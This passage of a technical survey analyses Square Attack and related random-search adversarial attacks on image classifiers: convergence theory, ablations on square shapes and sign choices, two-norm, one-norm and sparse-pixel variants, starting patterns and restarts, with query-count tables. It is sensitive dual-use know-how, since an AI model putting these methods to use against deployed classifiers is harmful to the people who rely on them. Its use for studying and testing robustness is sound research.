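While the gradient is long, the first term outweighs the second and the loss falls. It cannot keep falling forever, so the gradient must become short at some point. If the search runs for T rounds with the step size γ = γ₀/√T, the smallest expected gradient length during the run is at most

(2 / (γ₀B√T)) · (g(x₀) − E g(x_T₊₁) + γ₀²AL/2).

If the bracket stays about the same, halving this limit takes four times as many rounds.

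One-coloured squares do not satisfy the second condition. If v is the checkerboard of +1 and −1 described earlier, its inner product with any square of even side is zero. The starting stripes do not help, because a one-coloured square flips whole column segments of even height, and the effects within each segment cancel. So if the gradient is exactly a checkerboard, no even-sided square can change the loss to first order.

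The paper's supplement contains a slip in this example. It defines v at row k and column l as (−1)^(kl), which is −1 only where k and l are both odd. Every 2×2 square then contains one −1 and three +1s, and sums to 2. The supplement's calculation, −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, is correct for the checkerboard (−1)^(k+l), and the counterexample works with that definition.

Squares in which every pixel has its own random sign have no such blind spot. By the Khintchine inequality, a sum with random signs has an average magnitude of at least 1/√2, or 0.707, times the root of the summed squares. The four-pixel example in the first section gave 0.75 for a gradient of length 1, which is consistent with this. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the inequality to show that

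E|⟨δ, v⟩| ≥ √2 · ε · (h²/w²) · ‖v‖,

so the second condition holds. The theorem thus supports a variant with independent signs, which needs twice as many queries as the attack that they recommend.

The theorem does not fully describe that variant either. It assumes a smooth loss, which networks with ReLU do not have, and it leaves out clipping. The proof lets squares that cross one edge of the image continue at the opposite edge. It also requires steps that shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows, but the attack always changes pixels by 2ε and cannot shrink the square below one pixel. A small gradient only means that the search has reached a flat part of the loss, where the network may still classify the image correctly.

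*Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik, 2019) gives general theory for this kind of search. Its method steps both forwards and backwards from the current point along a random direction and keeps the best of the three points. The theory also requires a minimum average alignment with every possible gradient, which rules out directions that are all perpendicular to one vector, as even-sided squares are. The number of evaluations in its guarantee grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, which is 150,528 for a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, so such guarantees are little help in understanding attacks that succeed within a hundred queries.

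The blind spot is probably a minor problem on ImageNet. The schedule includes odd sides, such as 35 and 25, but these help only slightly, because an odd-sided square has the same inner product with a checkerboard as a single pixel. More importantly, in the wave experiments, ImageNet networks were most sensitive to low and middle frequencies, so their gradients contain relatively little of the checkerboard pattern. An attacker could also restore the theorem's second condition by using independent signs in a small share of the rounds.

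### Which choices save queries

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the shape and the signs separately on ResNet-50, using 1,000 images, a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. All versions in the table started from the vertical stripes. "Scattered" means the attack changes as many pixels as the square contains but picks them at random from the whole image.

| Changed pixels | Random signs | Mean queries | Median queries |
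|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | One per pixel and channel | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per channel | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One overall | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | 73 | 11 |

Every version had a failure rate of 0.0%, so the means cover the same images and are not biased by leaving out failures. The differences are also much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

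Gathering the pixels into a square has the largest effect. It cuts the mean number of queries by 78% when each channel has one sign and by 62% when all signs are independent. On squares, using one sign per channel instead of independent signs cuts the mean by 52%, and giving each channel its own sign instead of one sign for all three cuts it by 43%. Using a square instead of a rectangle cuts it by only 22%, about the same effect as the choice of starting pattern.

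Equal signs help less on scattered pixels than on squares, reducing the mean number of queries by just 15%. This is expected from the smoothness of the gradient, because nearby slopes tend to agree and distant ones do not. Equal signs matter mostly for difficult images. They lower the median only from 15 to 11 queries on squares and raise it slightly on scattered pixels.

Squares beat scattered pixels even when all signs are independent, needing 153 queries against 401. Smoothness of the gradient alone does not obviously explain this, because random signs have no systematic alignment with a smooth gradient in either case. A likely explanation is that clipping also erases the existing pattern. A square erases it in one place, which helps if the pattern there was hindering the attack. Scattered pixels erase a little of it everywhere, in helpful and harmful places alike, so the search has much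 less chance to correct one bad area. Concentrating the change within a few filter windows may also help, as the geometric argument suggests.

The comparison with rectangles changes size as well as shape. Andriushchenko and colleagues multiplied each side of the square by a separate random number drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. This keeps the average area the same, but individual areas vary widely, and half of the rectangles cover less than about 40% of the square's area. Half of all the rectangles are also more than three times as long as they are wide. The 20 extra queries could therefore come from the unusual sizes as well as from the shape. Testing rectangles with exactly the same area as the square would separate the two effects.

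Spreading the change over several squares makes the attack worse. Wang added up to 16 squares per query:

| Squares per query | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 78 | 32 |
| 2 | 225 | 84 | 32 |
| 4 | 253 | 102 | 36 |
| 8 | 345 | 139 | 53 |
| 16 | 431 | 194 | 78 |

With 16 squares, the attacker must keep or reject them all together, so good squares are rejected along with bad ones. At the starting size, they also cover about half of the image, which makes the change much less local. Wang did not shrink the squares to keep the total area constant, so the test does not show how much of the loss comes from the larger area.

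A test with another search method gives further evidence that the squares themselves matter. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (Roith, Bungert and Wacker, 2025) uses a method that keeps a group of perturbations, pulls them towards a weighted average that favours the best ones, and adds random noise. On ResNet-50, the method averaged 250 queries when it searched low-resolution perturbations and 96 when the noise consisted of random squares. On Inception v3, the mean fell from 417 to 227. The version with squares also used a group of 10 perturbations instead of 50 and gave more weight to the best ones, so the squares may not account for the whole improvement. Square Attack still needed fewer queries, averaging 73 on ResNet-50 and 197 on Inception v3.

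They also tried to describe the whole perturbation with a fixed set of 50 squares on top of the stripes. The colours stayed fixed, and the search adjusted only the squares' sizes and positions. This worked much worse, with failure rates of 9.5% on ResNet-50 and 20.9% on Inception v3. Square Attack can instead add a new square in every round, in any of the eight colours, and paint over old ones.

### Results against other attacks

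The table gives the results Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2020 for three ImageNet networks, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Each cell lists the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries.

| Attack | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16-BN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 0.3% / 197 / 24 | 0.0% / 73 / 11 | 0.0% / 31 / 1 |
| SignHunter | 1.0% / 471 / 95 | 0.1% / 129 / 39 | 0.3% / 95 / 43 |
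| Simplified CMA-ES on tiles, corners | 2.3% / 424 / 20 | 1.2% / 417 / 20 | 0.5% / 211 / 2 |
| CMA-ES on tiles, any value | 0.8% / 630 / 259 | 0.0% / 270 / 143 | 0.1% / 219 / 107 |
| Parsimonious | 1.5% / 722 / 237 | – | – |
| Bandits with tiles | 3.4% / 957 / 218 | 1.4% / 727 / 136 | 2.0% / 394 / 36 |

Square Attack had the lowest mean query count on every network, and no attack had a lower failure rate. SignHunter, the closest competitor on ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, needed between 1.8 and 3.1 times as many queries on average. Only the simplified CMA-ES had a lower median, 20 queries on Inception v3, but its mean there was more than twice as high and it failed on more images. Like Square Attack, it starts with coarse patterns at the corners of the box, but its fixed tiles make it slow on difficult images.

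Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the bandit attack and SignHunter themselves but took the figures for the Parsimonious attack and the two CMA-ES attacks from the original papers, so the comparison with those three is less direct. The means differ enough that a different choice of test images is unlikely to reverse the order.

Later tests have reproduced the main result. Wang measured means of 217, 78 and 31 queries for Square Attack on the same three networks, with failure rates of 0.5%, 0.0% and 0.0%. The bandit attack averaged 1,339, 854 and 596 queries in the same test. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, measured a mean of 221 queries and a median of 31 for Square Attack on Inception v3.

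Krone and colleagues compared Square Attack with their own attack, RIBA, which trains a very small network during the attack to predict how well a perturbation will work. On Inception v3, RIBA needed slightly more queries than Square Attack, with a mean of 239 and a median of 66. On the hardest 5% of images it needed fewer, averaging 2,069 against 2,779 for Square Attack. Random squares succeed quickly on easy images, but Square Attack makes no use of the candidates it rejects, and it rejects many on difficult images. RIBA stores the score of every perturbation it tries and trains its network on those scores.

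The order changed on CIFAR-10, where RIBA averaged 107 queries and Square Attack 147 against a ResNet-18 with a budget of 8/255. Krone and colleagues had tuned RIBA on this network and dataset, which may have given it an advantage. RIBA also relies on coarse patterns for ImageNet. It generates each perturbation at 32×32 pixels and enlarges it to the size of the photograph, so neighbouring pixels change together.

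## Paired peaks under the two norm, and shapes for sparser norms

Flat squares suit the infinity norm, but they use a lot of the budget under the two norm, which limits the combined size of all the changes. If an attacker uses the whole of the usual ImageNet budget of 5 on one square 50 pixels wide, in all three colour channels, each value in the square can change by 0.058 and the rest of the image must stay the same.

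To first order, the best two-norm perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so a value whose slope is ten times as steep gets ten times the change instead of the same change. Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that two-norm perturbations tend to be localised, with large changes to some pixels and very small changes to most others. They designed a second version of Square Attack to imitate this.

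### Building the feature

The feature fills a window of h×h pixels. Each half of the window has a centre, where the change is largest, and the change shrinks in square rings around it. Let r be a pixel's distance from the centre, counted as the larger of its row distance and its column distance, and let n be h/2, rounded down. The value at distance r is

1/(r + 1)² + 1/(r + 2)² + … + 1/(n + 1)².

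For h = 8, n is 4, so the centre gets 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 = 1.464. Each step outwards drops the largest remaining term:

| Distance from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1.464 | 0.464 | 0.214 | 0.103 | 0.040 |
| Pixels in each half | 1 | 8 | 11 | 8 | 4 |

The other half of the window has the same shape with the opposite sign. Half the time, the attack turns the pattern on its side, so that one peak lies above the other instead of next to it.

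The centre pixel accounts for 48% of the squared norm of its half of the window, and the centre and its eight neighbours together account for 87%. This concentration helps if the important values of the gradient are also concentrated in small areas. If the gradient were equal at every pixel in one half of the window, the peak's inner product with it would be only 71% of that of a flat block with the same two norm. If the gradient were nonzero only at the nine central pixels, and equal across them, the peak's inner product would be 54% larger than the flat block's.

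Pairing is a separate design choice, and it works best where the gradient changes sign between the two halves of the feature. When the halves have the same size, their values cancel, so a paired feature has no first-order effect where the gradient is uniform across the window.

### Moving the budget between windows

The perturbation normally uses the whole budget from the start, so the attack can strengthen one area only by weakening another. SimBA cannot do this, because it never takes back a step. In each round, Square Attack picks two windows of the same size at random positions and moves the budget from the second to the first. It does the following in each colour channel:

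1. Scale the feature to length 1 and give it a random sign.
2. Scale the existing perturbation in the first window to length 1 and add the feature to it.
3. Set the second window to zero.
4. Rescale the blend in the first window so that it uses the budget that both windows held, plus an equal share of any unused budget.

The attack then clips the pixel values, submits the image and keeps the change if the loss falls. The window shrinks on the same kind of schedule as the flat squares, but the first window covers 10% of the image instead of 5%. On a 224-pixel image, that makes it 71 pixels wide.

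Write ν for the current perturbation and c for the number of channels. In each channel, step 4 gives the first window the length

√(‖ν in both windows‖² + (ε² − ‖ν‖²)/c).

By Proposition 1 of the paper, the new perturbation has a two norm of exactly ε before clipping. Pixels outside the two windows do not change. Across all channels, the squared norm of both windows moves into the first window, along with the unused amount, ε² − ‖ν‖². The squares therefore add up to ‖ν‖² + ε² − ‖ν‖² = ε². If the windows overlap, their shared pixels count once.

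A small example has one channel, windows of two pixels and a budget of 0.6, so the squared budget is 0.36. The first window holds (0.3, 0), the second holds (0, 0.4), and the rest of the image contributes 0.11 to the squared norm. Scaled to length 1, the new feature is (0.6, −0.8) and the existing pattern in the first window is (1, 0), so the blend is (1.6, −0.8). The two windows together contributed 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 to the squared norm, so the blend must have length 0.5, which makes it (0.447, −0.224). The second window becomes (0, 0), and the squared norm is still 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. With the opposite random sign, the first window would have become (0.224, 0.447).

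Clipping can leave some of the budget unused. If the first pixel were originally 0.7, a change of 0.447 would take it above 1, so clipping would reduce the change to 0.3. The squared norm would fall to 0.25, and the next round would use the unused 0.11 in whichever window it strengthened.

The old pattern and the new feature have equal weight in the blend, so an update adjusts the first window instead of overwriting it as a flat square does. But a candidate also erases the pattern in the second window, and if that pattern was useful, the change to the first window has to outweigh the loss. Improvements are therefore harder to find than under the infinity norm.

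### How much the shape contributes

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three versions of the feature on ResNet-50:

| Feature | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Paired peaks | 616 | 170 |
| Single peak | 650 | 171 |
| Peaks with randomised signs | 1,050 | 324 |

Randomising the signs does not change the feature's two norm, but the attack then needs 70% more queries on average and almost twice as many at the median. Under the infinity norm, independent signs similarly increased the mean number of queries, roughly doubling it. Coherent signs therefore help under both norms, as one would expect from the smoothness of the gradient.

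There is much less evidence that the second peak helps, and pairing may save a few queries or none. Ten runs of the final attack with different seeds averaged 638 queries, with a standard deviation of 12. The run with 616 queries was therefore fairly lucky, and the single peak's 650 is only one standard deviation above the ten-run average. The medians differ by one query.

Convolution supports pairing more obviously than any other part of the design. Edge filters respond strongly where regions of opposite sign meet, and a pair of opposite peaks creates such a boundary. However, the measured benefit of pairing is too small to confirm that this is why the attack works.

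The ablation supports using coherent signs, but it does not show how much the attack gains from concentrating the change in a peak. Comparing against a flat square with the same two norm would help measure that gain.

Andriushchenko and colleagues offer no theory for the paired peaks comparable to their analysis of flat squares. Proposition 1 guarantees only that the perturbation has the right size. They give no convergence theorem and no counterpart to the argument that a square contains the most filter windows.

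### Comparison with bandits and SimBA

The following results are for Inception v3 with a two-norm budget of 5 and at most 10,000 queries. The last column covers only the images on which all three attacks succeeded.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Mean queries, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |
| Bandits with tiles | 9.8% | 1,486 | 536 |
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |

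SimBA's low overall mean query count excludes the many images on which it failed. On the shared images, Square Attack needs 34% fewer queries than the bandit attack and 46% fewer than SimBA.

The two-norm version does not do better in every setting. In targeted attacks on Inception v3, it failed on 33.5% of images, more than either of the other two attacks.

The infinity-norm version of Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, compared with 1,100 for the two-norm version. The usual two-norm budget is much tighter, so this difference does not mean that paired peaks are worse features than flat squares.

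### Sparser peaks under the one norm

The one norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An attacker with a one-norm budget of 12 could change twelve values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.004 each. To first order, the best choice is to change the value with the steepest slope as far as the range from 0 to 1 allows, then the value with the second steepest slope, and so on until the budget runs out. On a random image, a value can move by 0.5 on average in the direction the attacker wants, so a budget of 12 should cover about 24 values. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, calculated an average of 24.7.

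Croce and Hein adapted Square Attack to the one norm, keeping both the paired peaks and the transfer between two windows. In this norm, the budgets of the two windows add up without squares. Clipping the pixel values after each update, as the other versions do, gave poor results, so they instead multiplied the whole candidate perturbation by three and then found the closest perturbation that respects both the budget and the pixel range.

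To find it, the attack subtracts one constant from the size of every change, sets any negative results to zero, and caps the rest at the room each pixel has left. Suppose a perturbation raises three pixels by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a budget of 1 and room for 0.7 in each pixel. It already fits, so plain clipping would not change it. Multiplying by three gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.6 then leaves 1.2, 0.3 and 0, and the cap reduces the first to 0.7. The result still uses the whole budget, but the largest change has grown and the smallest has disappeared. Repeating this in every round makes the perturbation sparser than the feature that produced it.

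Croce and Hein tested the attack on twelve CIFAR-10 models with a perturbation budget of 12 and a limit of 5,000 queries. The table gives robust accuracy for four of them. Their gradient attack, APGD, is white-box and adjusts how many values it changes at each step. The Pointwise Attack and ADMM are earlier black-box methods.

| Model | No attack | APGD | Square Attack | Pointwise | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
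| Trained against one-norm attacks | 87.1% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 79.7% | 86.3% |
| Trained against two-norm attacks | 89.1% | 27.1% | 50.3% | 70.5% | 85.9% |
| Trained against infinity-norm attacks | 88.7% | 8.0% | 28.0% | 57.6% | 69.3% |
| Defence that obscures gradients | 79.4% | 41.4% | 20.2% | 36.2% | 78.5% |

Square Attack was the strongest black-box attack on all twelve models. On eleven of them, the white-box attack APGD did better, leaving a robust accuracy between 8 and 23 percentage points lower. The last model in the table has a defence that makes gradients misleading but leaves the scores usable. Three of the white-box attacks barely affected that model, and the best white-box attack left a robust accuracy of 33.3%, compared with 20.2% for Square Attack.

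All the one-norm tests used paired peaks, so they do not show that this shape suits the one norm. The results mainly support the new way of enforcing the budget.

### A few pixels of any colour

Some attackers can change only a fixed number of pixels but can give them any colour. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) presents random-search attacks for three such limits: a few pixels anywhere, a square patch, and a frame around the edge of the image.

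The attack on k separate pixels uses no shape. It starts with k random pixels and sets each to a random extreme colour, with every channel at 0 or 1. In each round, it restores some of these pixels, picks the same number of new ones from the rest of the image, and gives those random extreme colours. With k = 50, it swaps about eight pixels per round at first and one at the end.

The table compares this attack with the patch and frame attacks described below, each limited to 10,000 queries. The query counts in the table include failed attacks, unlike most of those given so far.

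| Allowed change | Pixels | VGG-16-BN: success, mean, median | ResNet-50: success, mean, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 50 pixels | 50 | 97.6% / 737 / 88 | 94.6% / 1,176 / 150 |
| Any 150 pixels | 150 | 100% / 171 / 25 | 100% / 359 / 49 |
| 20×20 patch | 400 | 87.8% / 2,160 / 429 | 79.5% / 2,808 / 438 |
| Frame two pixels wide | 1,776 | 90.2% / 2,366 / 763 | 94.0% / 1,992 / 588 |

Fifty pixels are 0.1% of the image. The next-best black-box attack that worked within the query limit, which estimated gradients, succeeded with 50 pixels on 49.1% of images for VGG-16-BN and 38.0% for ResNet-50. Random search even beat white-box attacks, which have full access to the network. It left VGG-16-BN with an error rate of 98.2%, compared with 87.0% for the strongest white-box attack under the same pixel limit. Croce and colleagues attribute this to the pixel limit, because each pixel is either changed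 or not, and gradient methods, which move in small continuous steps, handle such choices badly.

Targeted attacks also worked but needed many more queries. With 150 pixels and a limit of 100,000 queries, they succeeded on 98.2% of images for VGG-16-BN (mean 9,895 queries) and 95.6% for ResNet-50 (mean 14,470).

Unlike the paired peaks, this attack has some theory behind it, for a linear classifier with inputs of 0 or 1. Suppose there are d inputs and the attacker may flip k of them. Estimating every weight takes about d queries. But the attacker may not need the k best inputs, and any k of the m best may be enough. Croce and colleagues proved that a search that swaps one input at a time finds such a set in an expected number of queries below

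(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2)/(m − k).

When i of the k chosen inputs are already among the m best, a swap adds another if it removes one of the k − i others and brings in one of the m − i good inputs still outside the set. This happens with probability (k − i)/k · (m − i)/(d − k), and summing the expected waiting times gives the result. For d = 150,528, k = 150 and m = 15,000, the limit is about 10,600 queries, or 7% of d. The saving comes from accepting any k of the m best inputs instead of requiring the k best, so it disappears as m approaches k. The theorem is at best a rough guide to the experiments, because neural networks are linear only in small regions around an image and this attack changes the image's pixels as much as possible.

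### Patches and frames

An attacker can change every pixel inside a patch freely, which amounts to an infinity norm with a budget of 1. Patch-RS, the version for patches, therefore uses one-coloured squares again, painting each in one of the eight extreme colours. After every four such rounds, it tries to move the patch for one round. In a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, the squares start about 13 pixels wide and shrink to single pixels. Near the end, the attack changes one colour channel at a time.

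Most of the success of Patch-RS comes from features that already existed. Patch-RS succeeded on 87.8% of images for VGG-16-BN, and the same search succeeded on 85.6% when the original Square Attack generated the patch's content. Part of that small difference comes from a different starting pattern. With SignHunter generating the content, the search succeeded on 82.6%. An attack that estimated gradients succeeded on 55.1%, and one that chose from a ready-made dictionary of patches succeeded on 46.1%. Patch-RS worked better when it used more queries on the patch's content than on its position. When Croce and colleagues instead made nine position updates for each content update, its success rate fell to 76.8%.

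They also searched for universal patches of 50 by 50 pixels, each meant to make the classifier assign any image to one chosen class. On VGG-16-BN, the original squares had an average success rate of 72.9%, similar to the specialised version's 70.8%. Success depended far more on the target class. On ResNet-50, Patch-RS reached 92.5% for "digital clock" and 0.0% for "colobus", a kind of monkey.

Frames need a different shape because a square that has to fit inside a frame two pixels wide can be at most 2×2, so each update changes very little. Frame-RS instead places one corner of a larger square on the frame and recolours only the overlap, which is usually a short strip along the edge. It succeeded on 90.2% of images on VGG-16-BN and 94.0% on ResNet-50, compared with 77.8% and 80.7% when the squares had to fit inside the frame. Frame-RS also used a different starting pattern and added single-channel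 updates, so the new shape may not account for the whole improvement. Still, the comparison shows how a good feature can become a poor one when the allowed region changes, even if the network stays the same.

### What changes with the norm

Attacks on ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN used flat squares, paired peaks or scattered pixels, depending on the norm. The networks' filters were the same each time, so convolution cannot explain why the designers chose such different shapes. The first-order argument explains most of the difference. An infinity-norm attacker gains from changing every pixel, a two-norm attacker should concentrate on pixels that strongly affect the loss, and an attacker limited to a few pixels should change only those that affect it most.

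Under the infinity norm, gathering the changed pixels into a square saved most of the queries, but under a limit on the number of pixels, 50 scattered pixels fooled both networks more often than a patch of 400 adjoining ones. A patch has to include many pixels with little influence, while a search that chooses pixels individually can replace them one by one. Compact updates can still be efficient when a compact final perturbation is not. The infinity-norm experiment compared the shapes of single updates, and the final perturbation could still cover the whole image, whereas the pixel limit applied to the final perturbation.

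Coherent signs carry over between norms better than any particular shape does. They clearly help flat squares and peaks, and the patch and frame attacks still recolour whole regions at once. The scattered pixels have independent colours, but they are usually too far apart for the smoothness of the gradient to matter. Swapping small clusters of pixels in a single colour, with the total number of changed pixels fixed, could test whether smoothness matters for pixel attacks too.

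Every version of the search is also designed to use its full budget from the first query and to make smaller changes as it goes on. Croce and colleagues tested the shrinking changes for scattered pixels on VGG-16-BN. Swapping only a few pixels throughout still gave a high success rate but raised the median number of queries, while swapping many throughout lowered the success rate. This pattern reflects how random search works, and it would probably hold for a classifier without convolutions.

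## How the starting pattern affects results

An attack that uses its whole perturbation budget from the first query needs a complete perturbation before the attacker has learned anything about the image. Under the infinity norm, Square Attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each column and colour channel, the attacker picks +ε or −ε at random with equal probability and applies it to the whole column. An image 224 pixels wide requires 224 × 3 = 672 random choices, and each stripe gets one of eight colours.

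Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the stripes with three other starting patterns on ResNet-50, using the final version of the squares each time. The failure rate was 0.0% with all four.

| Starting pattern | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Randomly placed squares | 90 | 20 |
| Independent random signs | 91 | 26 |

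Across the ten seeds from the first section, the standard deviation was only 2 queries for the mean and 1 for the median. So the 10-query gap between vertical and horizontal stripes is too large to be luck, unless the other starts vary much more between runs. The gap between random squares and independent signs is well within the variation.

Starting with stripes instead of independent signs cut the median number of queries by 58% but the mean by only 20%. The gap was larger in a version of the attack that changes scattered pixels with independent signs. Stripes cut that version's median from 132 queries to 48, but its mean was 401 with stripes and 393 without them. A good start evidently helps most on easy images. On hard ones, the search probably has to replace so much of the starting pattern that it hardly matters.

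### Success on the first query

On VGG-16-BN, every attack succeeded and the median was 1 query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

This rate is surprisingly high for a random pattern. If the margin changed linearly with the perturbation, reversing every sign in a pattern would reverse its effect. A pattern and its reverse are equally likely, so at most half of the draws could lower the margin, and many of those would not lower it enough to cause a misclassification. For many images, then, the stripes must lower the margin with either sign. One likely reason is that the margin depends on the highest-scoring of the 999 incorrect classes. A pattern may raise one incorrect class above the correct one, and its reverse may do the same for a different class.

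The first query also succeeds so often because the usual budget is large. Yin and colleagues found that a single wave with an ℓ2 norm of 15.7 could push accuracy on ImageNet below 30%, and that some waves with a norm of 24 pushed it below 10%. With a budget of 0.05, the stripes have an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 × √150,528, or about 19.4, which is between those two values. When Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the budget to 4/255, the median rose to 115 queries on VGG-16-BN, 213 on ResNet-50 and 391 on Inception v3.

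### What the stripes contain

Andriushchenko and colleagues justify the stripes by citing the Fourier heat maps of Yin and colleagues, but do not analyse the pattern itself. The calculations below follow only from the definitions of the patterns and are not taken from their paper.

Vertical stripes do not change from top to bottom, so all their power is at purely horizontal frequencies. Each column's sign is chosen independently, so on average the power is spread equally over all 224 of these frequencies, from a flat colour to a change of sign at every pixel. When each pixel's sign is chosen independently instead, the same total power is spread over all 224 × 224 = 50,176 frequencies. Stripes therefore put, on average, 224 times as much power into each purely horizontal frequency as independent pixels do.

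The stripes therefore contain low and middle frequencies as well as high ones, even though they are as thin as possible. They have 28% of their power at frequencies of up to 31 cycles, the range that the main ImageNet heat maps cover, while independent signs have only 8% there. The stripes can thus exploit sensitivity to all of these frequencies.

A stripe is a tile 224 pixels high and one pixel wide, so the first-order argument for square tiles also applies to it. Stripes have a larger average inner product with the gradient than independent signs do if averaging the gradient down each column keeps more than 1/224 of its summed squares. This is equivalent to a cosine similarity above 0.067 between the gradient and its column-averaged version. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not measure this similarity, but it would be easy to compute on any network whose gradients are available.

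Large squares have much more of their power at low frequencies than stripes do. A one-coloured square 50 pixels wide has about 81% of its power at frequencies of four cycles or fewer in both directions, compared with 4% for stripes. The patterns also differ in how much they change a 3×3 filter's response, and the table gives the average size of that change. The flat filter has nine weights of +1, the vertical-edge filter is the one from the first section, and the horizontal-edge filter is the same filter turned on its side.

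| Filter | Inside a one-coloured square | Vertical stripes | Independent signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 9ε | 4.5ε | 2.46ε |
| Vertical edge | 0 | 3ε | 1.88ε |
| Horizontal edge | 0 | 0 | 1.88ε |

A square disturbs edge filters only along its sides, while the stripes disturb the vertical-edge filter across the whole image. Starting with stripes may therefore add fine detail that large squares lack.

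Each accepted square erases the stripes beneath it, but on ResNet-50 the successful perturbation is still mostly stripes for at least half of the images. The median attack tries ten squares after the start, each covering 5% of the image. Even if it accepted all ten, about 60% of the image (0.95¹⁰) would keep its original stripes on average.

The attack needed 73 queries when it started from one-pixel vertical stripes and 90 when it started from randomly placed squares. The argument for squares does not explain this difference. It is based on the number of filter windows that lie wholly inside the changed area, and a start that changes every pixel contains every window, whatever the signs of the changes. The smoothness of the gradient is a reason to prefer wide areas of one colour, which favours the squares over the thin stripes. Perhaps starting with squares helps little because the search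 would soon add them anyway.

### Vertical or horizontal?

Andriushchenko and colleagues do not explain why vertical stripes did better than horizontal ones, and they report no experiments on the cause. Convolution alone cannot explain the difference, because a network with square filters and the same stride in both directions treats rows and columns alike until training sets its weights.

If the preference is systematic, it must come from the photographs or from how they were used in training. Photographs have an up and a down, with horizons, standing people and upright buildings. Training also commonly flips images left to right but not top to bottom. Either asymmetry could make a network more sensitive to stripes in one direction.

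The preference for vertical stripes could also be specific to one set of weights. The seed study varied the attack's random choices but always used the same ResNet-50, so it does not show how another network would respond. Running both starting patterns on several ResNet-50s, each trained separately on the same photographs, would test this. If vertical stripes worked better on nearly all of them, the cause would have to be the data or the training procedure.

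### A weaker effect under the two norm

The two-norm version of Square Attack starts from a 5-by-5 grid of tiles. Each tile contains the same paired peaks that the attack later uses for its updates, with a random sign for each colour channel. The attack then rescales the grid to the budget. In torchattacks, the tiles are 44 pixels wide on a 224-pixel image, which leaves a two-pixel border unchanged.

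Andriushchenko and colleagues compared this grid with three other starting patterns on ResNet-50. In the uniform start, every value changes by the same amount with a random sign. The Gaussian start is a random point at distance ε from the original image.

| Starting pattern | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of paired peaks | 0.7% | 616 | 170 |
| Vertical stripes | 0.8% | 655 | 186 |
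| Uniform | 0.8% | 660 | 187 |
| Gaussian | 0.4% | 696 | 189 |

The grid had the lowest mean, but that mean came from the lucky run described earlier. Compared with the ten-seed average of 638 queries, the stripes and the uniform start are less than two standard deviations worse, and only the Gaussian start is clearly slower.

The Gaussian start also had the lowest failure rate, which accounts for some of its higher mean query count. Its success rate was 0.3 percentage points higher than the grid's. Even if each of these extra successes took nearly 10,000 queries, they would add only about 28 queries to the mean, while the gap is 80. An attacker who cares most about success might still prefer the Gaussian start, but with at most 1,000 images tested, the difference is only about three images.

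Several things may explain why the start matters less here. The first is that the starting stripes are faint. When a two-norm budget of 5 is spread evenly over the whole image, each value changes by only 0.013, or 3.3/255. This is below the 4/255 at which the infinity-norm attack already needed a median of 213 queries on the same network. Stripes this faint rarely fool the network by themselves, so the attack has to concentrate the budget in a few places, whatever the start.

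The updates also remove the starting pattern faster. Each of the first windows covers 10% of the image, and every accepted update changes two windows. After five accepted updates, about 35% of the image would still have its original pattern, compared with about 77% under the infinity norm. Finally, the search is much longer, so saving 15 queries at the beginning makes little difference to a mean of more than 600.

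### Restarts

A restart discards the current perturbation and begins again from a new random start. Torchattacks, which uses the stripes for the infinity norm and the grid for the two norm, runs the attack once by default. If the user asks for more runs, each later run attacks only the images on which earlier runs failed. The query limit applies to each run, so ten runs with the default limit of 5,000 can use 50,000 queries on one image.

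The library also sets the random seed to 0 by default, so running the attack twice on the same batch gives the same stripes both times. A researcher has to change the seed to measure how much the results depend on chance.

The number of queries an attack needs varies more between random seeds on networks that are hard to fool. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the infinity-norm attack with ten seeds on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The mean number of queries averaged 299 across seeds, with a standard deviation of 47 (16%), compared with 3% on ResNet-50. They suggest that a favourable start or favourable squares can matter more when adversarial examples are harder to find.

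Robust accuracy hardly varied, averaging 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, or about one image in 1,000. Restarts could still help, because a standard deviation of one image could come from four images on which each run succeeds half the time, or from about fifty images on which each run succeeds 2% of the time. In the second case, fifty independent runs would succeed at least once on about 64% of those images.

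For their main MNIST results, Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 restarts with 20,000 queries each, so the attack could use up to a million queries on one image. This makes sense for testing a defence, where the aim is to find every weakness. For an attacker who pays for each query, a restart is expensive because it discards all the progress the search has made.

### Starts for attacks that see only labels

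A score-based attack can improve almost any starting pattern, because each useful square changes the scores a little. An attacker who sees only the predicted label gets no such feedback until the label changes.

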